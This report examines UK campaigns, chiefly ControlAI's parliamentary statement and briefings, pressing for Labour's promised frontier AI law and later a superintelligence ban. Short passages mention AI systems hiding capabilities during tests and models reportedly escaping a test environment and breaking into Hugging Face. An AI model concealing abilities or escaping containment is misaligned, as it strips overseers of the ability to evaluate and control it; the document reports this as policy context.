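# Campaigns for the UK's promised frontier AI law

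## The promised law and the ways Parliament can press for it

Before the UK general election of July 2024, the Labour Party promised a law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, which a handful of companies build. Labour won, but by 4 December 2026 neither Keir Starmer nor Andy Burnham, who succeeded him as prime minister in July 2026, had introduced the law in Parliament. Campaign groups, researchers, MPs and peers (members of the unelected House of Lords) have pressed ministers to keep the promise, and some want stricter rules than Labour offered.

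### What Labour promised

In its 2024 manifesto, quoted by Computer Weekly, Labour promised to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The same sentence included a pledge to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes. Binding regulation means enforceable duties that Parliament sets in law. Until then, the AI companies had made only voluntary safety commitments, which they could drop without penalty.

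The wording softened a little once Labour was in office. On 17 July 2024 Charles III read the King's Speech, in which ministers set out their planned laws for the parliamentary session. He told the Lords that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models (Euronews, 2024). Many observers had expected a bill, but none of the more than 35 in the speech was specifically about AI, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). The law firm Harbottle & Lewis' *The King’s Speech and the AI Bill* identified two related bills, a data bill and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Campaigners later tried to use the second for their own purposes.

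Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech* notes that neither the speech nor its briefing notes indicated what the promised frontier bill would contain. Expectations therefore rested on what Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary after the election, had said in opposition. In February 2024 he said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share their test data. A pre-election briefing, Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?*, describes much the same plan, in which Labour would keep the voluntary commitments but give them legal force, and would require frontier developers to release safety data. Kyle also wanted companies to report plans to train models beyond certain capabilities, to test them under independent oversight and to keep their information secure. These proposals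 would have made a much narrower law than the EU's AI Act, and none of them would have banned a kind of AI outright.

Starmer's government never introduced the promised frontier AI bill. Parliament's main fight over AI in those years was about copyright, as the two Houses sent the Data (Use and Access) Bill back and forth. A September 2026 article on Mondaq calls that the last significant development and notes that it was not an AI regulation bill as such. Burnham took over in July 2026 and in his first week abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Kyle had run, three years after its creation. Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, writes that the new prime minister scattered technology policy across government. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) presented the wider reorganisation as a way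 to build a stronger and more strategic centre. According to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, AI regulation went to an enlarged business department, while AI strategy and the government's AI testers went to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. The promised bill therefore no longer had an obvious department to lead it. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said at Labour's autumn conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. On 12 October, however, he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The current session began only in May 2026, so Mondaq's article puts the next King's Speech in late 2027 at the earliest, though ministers can legally introduce a bill in the middle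 of a session.

### Frontier AI, superintelligence and the 2023 extinction statement

The systems that count as "frontier AI" change over time. Lawyers at Pinsent Masons used the term in 2024 for next-generation systems that companies had yet to release, and a model that was at the frontier that summer is well behind it now. Anyone drafting the promised frontier bill would have to set a threshold that still makes sense a few years later, which is harder than naming today's models.

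Superintelligence, by contrast, is hypothetical AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Those who want special rules for it believe, as Breese puts it, that it could surpass or outmanoeuvre human control. No company claims to have built it yet, though several are trying. Some campaigners want what Labour originally promised, which is duties on companies whose models already exist. Others want a prohibition, a legal ban on developing superintelligence, or a moratorium, a ban that lasts for a limited time or until developers meet certain conditions. A bill that the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought to the Commons in 2026 belongs with the second group but has its own legal definition, which Mondaq's article summarises as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to the UK's security. That definition doesn't require the system to outperform people.

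Much of the campaigning relies on a text from before the election. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and public figures signed it. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

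Its value to campaigners lies in the last three names, because ministers find it awkward to dismiss a danger that the people building the technology have acknowledged in writing. ControlAI, a campaign group, drew on it for the campaign statement it asks parliamentarians to sign. The original statement's weakness is that it contains no policy. A company head could sign it in good faith and still prefer voluntary commitments to binding regulation, and the signatures do not show how likely each person thinks extinction is. They also do not amount to a consensus, since Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award (computing's highest prize) with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has long dismissed such fears.

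### Why government testers need the companies' consent

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body that Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests new frontier models before their public release. It relies on voluntary commitments that Sunak's ministers obtained from leading developers.

Parliament has never given AISI any powers of its own. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that in September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, described the consequences. Developers deal with AISI voluntarily, and regulators can neither test an AI system before its release nor stop a release they think too dangerous. In practice an unreleased model sits on its developer's own computers, so AISI needs the developer's permission to examine it. If the developer refuses, AISI can neither order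 it to give access nor ask a court to do so.

This gap matters in practice. According to Mondaq's article, Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before release, which raised fears of a strategy to keep new models under American control. A few weeks later, Narayan (2026) told MPs in a written statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government had been working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" for AISI. He said AISI's scientists, part of a staff of more than 100 technical specialists, were now evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He also wrote that the country could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks of their own products. But AISI does rely on those companies, at least for access, which ministers have to negotiate.

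The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill may change this slightly. It updates the rules that protect essential services such as hospitals, energy and water, and on 19 October 2026 the government proposed an AI amendment to it. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) to follow.

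Commentators disagree about how far the clause reaches. Smith (2026), in the opinion piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models, because a developer could count as a critical supplier once an energy company or data centre uses its model. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a more modest power to gather information after an incident in which someone has lost oversight or control of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision. Miller is chief technology officer of a security firm and wants tougher rules, so he has some reason to play the clause down, but his reading is closer to the government's account. Even the minister in charge was unclear about the scope. When the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked him for an example of what the clause would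 catch, he said he might have to write to her. Both readings could turn out right if the secondary legislation is wide enough.

As of 30 November the bill had not become law. That day Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement includes a commitment to pass the cyber bill but no commitment to a frontier bill.

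### How people outside government can press ministers

Someone without public office has eight main ways to press for the promised frontier AI bill, but most require an MP or peer to act.

| Tool | Who can start it | Must a minister answer? | Does Parliament vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Anyone | No | No |
| Open letter | Anyone | No | No |
| Oral question | An MP or peer who is not a minister | Yes, in person | No |
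| Question for short debate | A peer who is not a minister | Yes, at the end of the debate | No |
| Westminster Hall debate | A backbench MP or certain Commons committees | Yes, at the end of the debate | Not on the substance |
| New clause to a government bill | An MP or peer | Yes, if the clause comes up for debate | Only if its sponsor insists and, in the Commons, the Speaker allows it |
| Private member's bill | An MP or peer who is not a minister | Only if the bill gets a debate | Yes, at several stages, if time allows |
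| Select committee report | The committee's members | Yes, in writing, by convention | No |

A statement or open letter has no formal status in parliamentary procedure, so its influence depends on who signs it and who reports on it. When MPs and peers sign, campaigners also learn which members might use other parliamentary tools on their behalf.

Oral questions are the quickest of these. In the Commons, each department answers questions roughly every five weeks while the House is sitting, and a random draw decides which MPs get to ask. Each MP may ask one follow-up. A question in the Lords gets about ten minutes and other peers can join in, so a minister may face several hostile follow-ups on one subject. The minister must reply but can restate existing policy.

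A question for short debate exists only in the Lords. A peer opens with a speech, others follow, and a minister replies at the end, usually after an hour or an hour and a half. The nearest Commons equivalent is a debate in Westminster Hall, a second debating room away from the main chamber. MPs get a slot there through a ballot or by applying to the Backbench Business Committee. The Petitions Committee also considers for debate there any petition on Parliament's website that collects 100,000 signatures. MPs cannot hold a recorded vote in Westminster Hall, so ministers cannot be defeated in one there.

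A new clause is different because it could become law. The sponsor drafts extra text for a bill that the government is already taking through Parliament. The text has to fall within the bill's subject, which is why people who wanted rules on AI ended up writing amendments about cyber security. In the Commons, the chair then selects which amendments MPs will debate and groups them by theme. On 5 February 2026, the chair of the committee examining the cyber bill explained that the MP behind the first amendment in a group speaks first (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026). At the later report stage, any MP can propose a clause, and many get no decision. Sobel's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), a proposed clause for AI emergencies, was still listed on Parliament's website as awaiting consideration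 on 3 June.

If MPs do vote on a proposed clause, the government's majority usually decides the result. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that on 16 June MPs voted 255 to 77 to reject a clause that would have made ministers publish a strategy for reducing reliance on foreign technology. A clause has a better chance in the Lords, where no party has a majority and peers can move any amendment that is in order, because no Speaker selects among them. The Commons can still remove whatever the Lords add. Ministers may also respond to a clause they dislike by proposing a milder one, which then passes easily.

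A private member's bill lets its sponsor write a whole law. It goes through the same stages as a government bill, but with far less time. The Commons sets aside only 13 Fridays in a normal session, gives priority to 20 MPs chosen by ballot, and lets opponents talk until the time runs out unless at least 100 MPs vote to end the debate. A bill with a date for its second reading, the first debate on its principle, may therefore never get that debate if other bills are ahead of it. Mondaq's article says such bills rarely become law and often serve to raise awareness and put pressure on the government.

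Select committees are small cross-party groups of MPs, peers or both, and they choose their own inquiries. Outsiders can send written evidence, and the committee may call some of them as witnesses. This is one of the few ways to put a campaigner's argument on the official record in the campaigner's own words. The government is supposed to reply to a committee's report within two months, but it can reject every recommendation. Committees can also question ministers in person. The prime minister appears a few times a year before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, and Burnham set out his position there on 30 November.

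## ControlAI's statement and its briefings of MPs and peers

Since late 2024 the nonprofit ControlAI has asked MPs, peers and members of the devolved legislatures to sign its campaign statement. ControlAI's founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti, used to work at the AI safety company Conjecture, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. He and a small team had collected 125 signatories by 5 May 2026. The statement's four sentences don't all commit a signatory to the same thing.

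### What a signatory agrees to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies have called for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority. This refers to the 2023 extinction statement. Two of its signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, won their Nobel Prizes the following year.

The sentence accurately reports what other people have said, so a peer who thought human extinction from AI far-fetched could sign it without saying anything untrue. ControlAI tends to read more into it. When the Conservative peer Lord Goldsmith signed in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) told its followers that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". He may well believe in the threat, but his signature doesn't show that he does.

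The next two sentences separate useful AI from dangerous AI. Specialised systems, such as those that help with science and medicine, "boost growth, innovation, and public services", while superintelligent ones "would compromise national and global security". The signatories make these claims in their own voice, and the word "would" allows no exception for a superintelligence that people manage to control.

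The campaign statement doesn't define superintelligence, and the strength of its claim about national security depends on the definition. ControlAI's home page, *Superintelligent AI*, defines superintelligent AI as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. Such an AI would threaten national security almost by definition. If superintelligence only means AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, signatories also need to argue that nobody could keep such a system under control.

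The House of Lords Library, which prepares briefings for peers, is more cautious about that argument. It says AI systems could theoretically undermine human control if they developed abilities such as hiding what they can do during tests. It also says experts agree that current systems cannot do this, although some systems have begun to show rudimentary versions of these abilities. The latest evidence it cites on this point dates from December 2025. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a controlled test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. That probably made the statement's third sentence easier to believe than when most signatories agreed to it, though the models were well short of superintelligence.

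The two middle sentences also leave out most of the AI that people argue about, including the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which a law on frontier AI would cover. These models are neither superintelligent nor specialised in the way that a system for predicting protein shapes is.

The signatories make their demand in the statement's fourth sentence. They say the UK can have the benefits of AI and reduce its risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems. "Binding regulation" and "most powerful" come from Labour's 2024 manifesto, and no other promise by a UK government fits the description. Journalists read it the same way, including Hersey (2025), who described the campaign in *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation to prevent extinction* as a call for the government to deliver its commitment to legislate on frontier AI.

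The first three sentences of the campaign statement discuss extinction and superintelligence, but it ends by asking for the promised frontier bill. This makes it easy to sign, because a Labour MP can present it as party policy and a Conservative can present it as a complaint that Labour hasn't kept its word. The request is also fairly easy to meet. If ministers brought in a short bill that made a few companies share test data and report large training runs, which is roughly what Peter Kyle proposed before the election, they could fairly claim to have done what the signatories asked.

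### From cold email to signature

The fullest descriptions of the method come from García Martínez, the economist who leads ControlAI's work with UK parliamentarians. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025) covers the first months, and *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* continues the account to February 2026. She has reason to present her own work well, but she also reports a fair number of things that went badly.

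ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and started by messaging people who had never heard of it. García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow, and then found that writing to everyone worked better than she had expected. She followed up repeatedly, on the theory that a reply depends mostly on being near the top of an inbox at the right moment. She reports that nobody got angry with her for it and a few people thanked her.

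MPs and peers who agree to meet get a briefing of about 45 minutes, usually from two of ControlAI's staff. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met in the first months were only somewhat familiar with AI, and mainly used tools like ChatGPT for tasks such as getting help with a speech. An MP has three to five staff, who mostly handle constituents' problems and rarely have time to research AI for them. Some peers have no staff.

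The briefers begin with the 2023 extinction statement and hand over the list of people who signed it. García Martínez says that if she opened by claiming that AI could cause human extinction, the listener would ask how, and she would have to prove it as an unknown adviser from a campaign group. When the claim comes from Hinton, Bengio and the company heads, the listener asks why they are worried. She then explains that engineers don't write modern AI systems line by line as they do other software, but train them on large amounts of data and understand little of what goes on inside. She compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, whose makers have to show that their products are safe before anyone uses them.

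García Martínez then presents evidence of public support. In a survey by ControlAI and the pollster YouGov, 79% of people in the UK supported a national AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that their systems are safe before release. García Martínez also brings newspaper articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.

Then she asks them to sign. At the end of each meeting, she also asks which colleagues might be interested, and for an introduction if she has had trouble reaching them. The last step is public action, such as an article, a speech or a change to a bill. She learned to raise it early after one parliamentarian interrupted her halfway through to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?"

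ControlAI thinks of its campaign as a funnel. An assessment by lgonza and a co-author for the Effective Altruism Forum lists the stages as cold outreach, briefing, sign-up, public statement and parliamentary action. It is the most detailed assessment from outside ControlAI, but it is not independent. The writers disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, that this volunteer group collaborates with ControlAI and was founded by some of ControlAI's staff, and that ControlAI commented on their draft.

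A signature after such a meeting means that someone who knew little about AI heard one side's case for 45 minutes and agreed to a text that side had written. García Martínez could reply that much of what MPs hear about AI comes from technology companies, and several MPs told her they found it refreshing to hear about the risks. Many MPs back causes on no better basis. Still, the signatures are weak evidence that 125 parliamentarians have weighed the arguments about superintelligence and found them convincing.

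### The word "extinction" and the charge of hype

When ControlAI first showed the text to a number of staffers and MPs, they all said the same thing: "Nobody will add their name to a statement with the word extinction in it." García Martínez doesn't explain their reasons at length, but she agrees that more palatable messages exist, and says the first signatories felt they were taking a bigger risk than those who came later. An MP who talks about human extinction can easily look like a crank, especially if nobody else in Parliament is doing it.

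She kept the word "extinction" anyway, because leading experts used it to describe the danger and she didn't think it was her place to tone them down. She also asks how many people gave a piece of feedback, and says she needs far more evidence to change a core message than a minor one. The staffers turned out to be wrong, as more than 100 parliamentarians had signed within about a year. The wording of the first sentence may have helped, because signatories didn't have to predict extinction themselves and could point to Nobel laureates if a journalist called.

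Some parliamentarians raised another objection, that technology bosses talk up the dangers of AI to make their products sound powerful and attract investment. García Martínez calls this a fair concern but answers that scientists such as Bengio and Hinton have issued the same warnings, and that Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Current and former employees of the AI companies have also issued them, and some were willing to give up company shares worth millions of dollars. In September 2026, Miotti gave another example in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, warned that the people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

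These are good answers to the charge of hype, but they only show that the people giving the warnings are sincere. Sincere experts can still be wrong, and Yann LeCun, whose credentials match Hinton's, thinks these ones are. It is also odd that ControlAI cites company heads to parliamentarians, but its briefers turn to scientists and employees when someone questions the company heads' motives.

Other doubts were more basic. One parliamentarian told the briefers that a company's board would stop any system with unacceptable risks, because that is a board's job. A staffer said ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. García Martínez thinks many people struggle to take extinction seriously because the AI they have used is unimpressive. This skepticism was a bigger obstacle in early 2025 than after the incidents of summer 2026.

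### How many signed, and how fast

Sources differ on when ControlAI's campaign began. García Martínez writes that ControlAI began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024, and that systematic briefings followed from November. ControlAI's page about its UK work also gives November. lgonza dates the start of cold outreach to December 2024. The difference matters mainly for claims about speed. lgonza calculates that ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, among the fastest of the nine British campaigns compared, but this assumes sixteen months of work. Counting from September 2024 makes it twenty months and about 75 a year.

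The signatories accumulated as follows:

| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About two dozen (one in three of just over 70 briefed) |
| Early November 2025 | 85 |
| 11 November 2025 | 90 |
| 9 December 2025 | More than 100 |
| End of January 2026 | More than 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 (93 at Westminster, 32 in the devolved legislatures) |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 |

The first row is an estimate based on García Martínez's success rate. The January figure comes from Miotti (2026), which summarises the group's results up to then. All of these numbers come from ControlAI, including those that journalists and lgonza repeat. The names are public, though, so a parliamentarian who had not agreed to sign could object. The published list mistakenly includes the Labour MP Kim Johnson twice.

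García Martínez describes three phases of growth. The first ten or so signatories were the hardest to recruit, because nobody wants to go first. The next 30 or 40 came steadily, roughly in line with the number of briefings. After that, signatories began introducing colleagues, meetings became easier to get and support grew faster than the team's effort. In February 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

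She meant more than signatures, and by then MPs and peers were talking about superintelligence in debates and articles. But the rate of new signatures had slowed. ControlAI added about 11 a month from mid-May to 11 November 2025, and about 6 a month over the following six months. By the end of July its public total was still "more than 125". The team may have already reached most of the people who were easy to persuade, or it may have been spending its time on amendments and debates. Either way, compounding growth should not slow like this for long.

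Two success rates have been given for the briefings, one in three and one in two, but they are counted differently. García Martínez calculated the first in May 2025 as the share of parliamentarians she had met who signed when given a clear request. The second is lgonza's figure of 48.5% for the period up to May 2026, which Miotti rounds to one in two. It covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when they met ControlAI, and it leaves out anyone who signed without a meeting, for instance by email. These stricter rules would normally lower the rate, so the briefings probably did become more persuasive. But some of the increase must come from time alone, because people who met ControlAI in spring 2025 had another year to decide.

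Both rates leave out people who never replied. Those who accept a meeting about AI risk from a group they don't know are likely to be more open to the subject than the rest, so the rates don't show that half of Parliament would sign if ControlAI could reach them.

The 48.5% rate also suggests, though lgonza doesn't say so, that more than a third of the 125 signatories signed without a briefing or before theirs began. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by May 2026. Even if all of them had been first meetings with people who had not yet signed, that rate would give about 78 signatures, leaving about 47 unexplained. Some meetings were follow-ups, which widens the gap, while a few may have involved more than one parliamentarian, which narrows it. Signing without a briefing fits García Martínez's account of support spreading between colleagues, but it means that the 31 signatures a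 year lgonza estimates per adviser can't all be due to the briefings.

ControlAI has briefed a little over 150 parliamentarians in the UK. The larger totals in its publicity, over 200 parliamentarians in its *2025 Impact report* and more than 400 lawmakers on its home page, include other countries such as Canada and the United States. Of the 140 first briefings that García Martínez breaks down, 126 were with parliamentarians in person and 14 were only with their staff. MPs made up 42%, peers 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%.

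Of the 125 signatories, only the 93 in Westminster could vote on the promised frontier bill, and they divide almost equally between the two Houses. The Commons has 650 seats and the Lords has between about 750 and 850 members, depending on the date, so the 93 make up between 6% and 7% of Parliament. lgonza gives 8.9%, but that figure only works if all 125 signatories are divided by about 1,400, the size of the two Westminster Houses alone. It counts the 32 signatories from the devolved legislatures but leaves out the nearly 250 members of those legislatures who hadn't signed. Including them brings the share to about 7%.

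The devolved legislatures were the more receptive audience. The 32 signatories there held more than 11% of the 279 seats at the time. Scotland and Wales held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza's count, so some of the 32 may have left office since.

Half of 93 is about 46 MPs, less than half of the 100 votes that supporters of a private member's bill need to end a debate in the Commons.

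### Who the signatories are

The list covers a wide range of parties. Roughly 25 of the MPs on it are Labour, out of about 400. All four Plaid Cymru MPs elected in 2024 have signed, and so have all four Greens elected that year. A selection of the better-known names gives an idea of the spread:

| Signatory | Party or group | Best-known office or role |
|---|---|---|
| Viscount Camrose (Jonathan Berry) | Conservative | AI minister under Rishi Sunak |
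| Lord Browne of Ladyton | Labour | Former defence secretary |
| Lord Clement-Jones | Liberal Democrat | Technology spokesman in the Lords |
| Baroness Kidron | Crossbench (no party) | Led peers in the fight over AI and copyright |
| Lord Butler of Brockwell | Crossbench | Former head of the civil service |
| Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee | Non-affiliated, formerly Democratic Unionist | Former first minister of Northern Ireland |
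| Sir John Whittingdale MP | Conservative | Former culture secretary |
| Anneliese Dodds MP | Labour | Former development minister |
| John McDonnell MP | Labour | Former shadow chancellor |
| Liz Saville Roberts MP | Plaid Cymru | Leads the party's MPs |
| Naomi Long MLA | Alliance | Northern Ireland's justice minister when she signed |

Almost all the signatories with experience in the UK government have since left it. Serving ministers have to support government policy in public, so they cannot sign a text that accuses the government of not keeping a promise, which limits the support the campaign can show. Camrose's name is probably the most useful to ControlAI because he held the AI brief and can't be accused of not knowing the subject, but he is now in opposition. Several Labour signatories, including McDonnell and Rachael Maskell, often vote against their own leadership, and ministers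 are used to ignoring them.

### Does a signature cost anything?

The obvious objection to the statement is that signing takes little effort and doesn't commit a parliamentarian to vote for anything. To join the list, they only have to send ControlAI what its website calls "a quick email". The statement specifies no threshold for which models count, no regulator and no penalties, so signatories don't have to defend any of those details.

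lgonza takes the opposite view and places the request towards the high end of those in the comparison. Other campaigns asked MPs to join a caucus with broad principles, or to sign an early day motion, a Commons motion that almost never gets a debate. ControlAI asked for public support for specific and somewhat controversial regulation on a technical subject. When it started, lgonza adds, the only sitting legislator anywhere known to have signed a statement on extinction from AI was the US congressman Ted Lieu.

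Signing the statement probably became less risky over time. The first ten signatories risked embarrassment because they had few colleagues' names to point to, but by the hundredth the list included a former defence secretary and a former head of the civil service, so signing carried very little risk. The demand at the end was never controversial for Labour MPs, because they had stood for election on it. lgonza overstates the demand by calling it "specific", since it only asks the government to do what it promised.

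García Martínez half concedes the point when she explains how to tell whether a briefing went well. Parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that she has wasted their time, so she looks for actions, such as signing, introducing colleagues or sponsoring an event in Parliament. By the same reasoning, what parliamentarians do after signing should count for more than the signature, and some signatories have done more. In March 2026 Alex Sobel and 11 co-sponsors, including the signatories McDonnell and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne, proposed the clause on last-resort powers. Others have written articles or spoken in the two Lords debates of January 2026. Perhaps a couple of dozen of the 93 signatories have been this active, but they are the ones ministers have had to answer.

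### Money, constituents and the press

lgonza reports that ControlAI employed between 9 and 15 people over 2025 and early 2026, about three of whom focused on UK parliamentarians. Its best-known backer is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) and Digital Watch's *UK lawmakers push for binding rules on advanced AI* both mention his support. Tallinn has funded work on AI risk for many years, but he was also an early investor in Anthropic, so a strict frontier law would, if anything, cost him money.

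According to ControlAI's *About Us*, the group is a private company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the United States, a type of nonprofit that may lobby without restriction on issues related to its purpose. Neither form requires it to publish its donors' names. That is normal for campaign groups, but it is a weakness for one that warns parliamentarians about the influence of technology companies' money.

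The campaign also reaches parliamentarians through constituents. ControlAI runs an online tool that helps people write to their MP, and its mailing list has more than 200,000 subscribers, about a quarter of them in the UK. Miotti says that more than 30,000 people have sent over 160,000 messages to lawmakers, but this total includes the United States. lgonza puts the emails from UK subscribers at just over 10,000 and estimates that they led directly to only 5 to 10 signatures. Most were sent in the second half of 2025, too late to explain the early growth in signatures. García Martínez gives the tool more credit, saying that it makes MPs aware of the subject before she contacts them. That could well be true, and it would also help explain the signatories who never had a meeting.

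The campaign drew significant press coverage twice, first in December 2025, when The Guardian reported that more than 100 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement and other outlets followed. TechRepublic reported that the campaign urged Starmer to show independence from Washington and push for enforceable limits on frontier AI. Browne compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons. Miotti called the government's approach timid and said that mandatory standards might be necessary within two years. Officials replied that the UK already regulated AI through existing rules and that they had to avoid holding back innovation. This coverage was still about the promised frontier bill.

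By the following summer the emphasis had changed. Ahmed (2026), *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, published in Fortune on 30 July, described a campaign for the government to formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. More than 125 UK lawmakers backed the campaign, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari endorsed it. The Labour peer Luciana Berger, who led the effort according to Ahmed, spoke about the UK's reliance on American and Chinese models, the existential risk from superintelligence and the need for global regulation. She was also surprised at how far she had to scroll through the news to find reports of the Hugging Face attack. The article does not mention Labour's unkept promise, which is the only thing the campaign statement asks the government to act on.

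### From regulation to prohibition

With help from parliamentary lawyers, ControlAI wrote its own full draft of the promised bill and presented it to the prime minister's office. It now offers the text to any parliamentarian willing to take it up, and the actor and writer Sir Stephen Fry has urged MPs to introduce it as a private member's bill. On its website, ControlAI calls the draft "surgical", meaning that it targets frontier systems and leaves other AI alone. No minister adopted the draft. In September 2026 Sobel introduced a private member's bill, also drafted by ControlAI, that would ban superintelligence outright, which Labour never offered to do.

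The aim changed gradually. García Martínez writes that the campaign statement was meant to raise awareness and build a coalition, and that as parliamentarians understood the subject better, the conversations could turn to solutions, "specifically, the case for a prohibition in the foreseeable future". Outside events also encouraged the change. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, published a call to ban superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely. Signatures from Hinton and Prince Harry brought it wide coverage, including Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By September 2026 Miotti was arguing that only a worldwide prohibition could address the threat of extinction, and that slowing down AI development would do nothing about it.

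ControlAI's home page now leads with prohibition, and its UK contact tool invites people to ask their MP for a law that bans the development of superintelligence. A later version of its *Campaign Statement*, for German lawmakers, explicitly calls for an international regime to prohibit it. That version names Canada as the country that should negotiate the regime, so the group probably adapted the text from its Canadian campaign. The UK statement still had its original wording when lgonza copied it in May 2026.

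One argument for counting ControlAI's 125 signatories as supporters of a ban is that a ban is a kind of binding regulation, and anyone who agrees that superintelligent systems would compromise national security has accepted the main reason for one. Sobel (2025) reasons roughly this way in *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*. He wants the promised bill to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, with AISI as the regulator, and cites the more than 100 parliamentarians who had signed the campaign statement as people who share his concern.

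I don't think the argument holds up, mainly because of the fourth sentence. Signatories ask the government to deliver on "its promise", which was to regulate existing companies. Someone can believe superintelligence would be dangerous and still prefer testing, licensing or an emergency off-switch to a ban, or doubt that one country's ban would achieve anything.

Some signatories want to stop superintelligence. The Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath called in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* for the UK to lead a pause, and Browne (2026) argued that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition. Others have asked for different measures. Camrose told reporters that systems with existential risks should face explicit rules, including off-switches and independent oversight. Clement-Jones proposed a last-resort power to halt a runaway system. Berger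 told Ahmed that success for her would mean serious investment in the UK's own AI, formal recognition of the threat from superintelligence, and guardrails. Any of these three might also back a ban, but signing the campaign statement does not show that they would.

The September 2026 letter to Burnham gives a rough test of support for prohibition, because its signatories explicitly backed Sobel's bill. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed. Even if all of them had also signed the campaign statement, about 20 of the statement's 93 Westminster signatories were missing from the letter, and more were missing if the letter attracted anyone new. Some may just have missed the email. On this evidence, ControlAI can claim at most about three-quarters of its Westminster signatories as supporters of prohibition, and none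 of the devolved ones, whom the letter didn't include. It can claim all 125 signatories as supporters of the promised frontier bill, which the statement they signed backs.

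## Letters from researchers, civil society groups and PauseAI

ControlAI built its campaign on Labour's promise, but hardly any of the researchers, charities, newspapers and activists at PauseAI who wrote open letters about AI between 2024 and 2026 asked for the promised frontier bill. Most wanted a different law. The most prominent British letter about frontier AI before autumn 2026 was addressed to a company, Google DeepMind, and did not include a request for a law.

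### Advice on a bill with no text

In the second half of 2024 experts expected the bill to arrive, so they had little reason to write open letters and instead gave advice on its contents. That September the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, published a report on the coming law with academics from Oxford and Cambridge. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII*, they wanted existing regulators to go on handling most uses of AI, with more money and expertise, and opposed creating a new AI regulator or turning AISI into one. People from Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta contributed to the report. Sobel later argued that AISI should be the regulator.

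Another group of experts met to discuss how a British law could influence AI developers abroad. In the Oxford Martin School's *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, they recommended offering free safety evaluations to developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to give them a reason to join the scheme.

This kind of advice is useful only to a minister who is drafting proposals. Peter Kyle had said he would "shortly launch a consultation" on his, but more than a year later his department still hadn't held one, according to PoliticsHome's *Labour must deliver its promised AI bill*. Researchers therefore had no official text to support or criticise.

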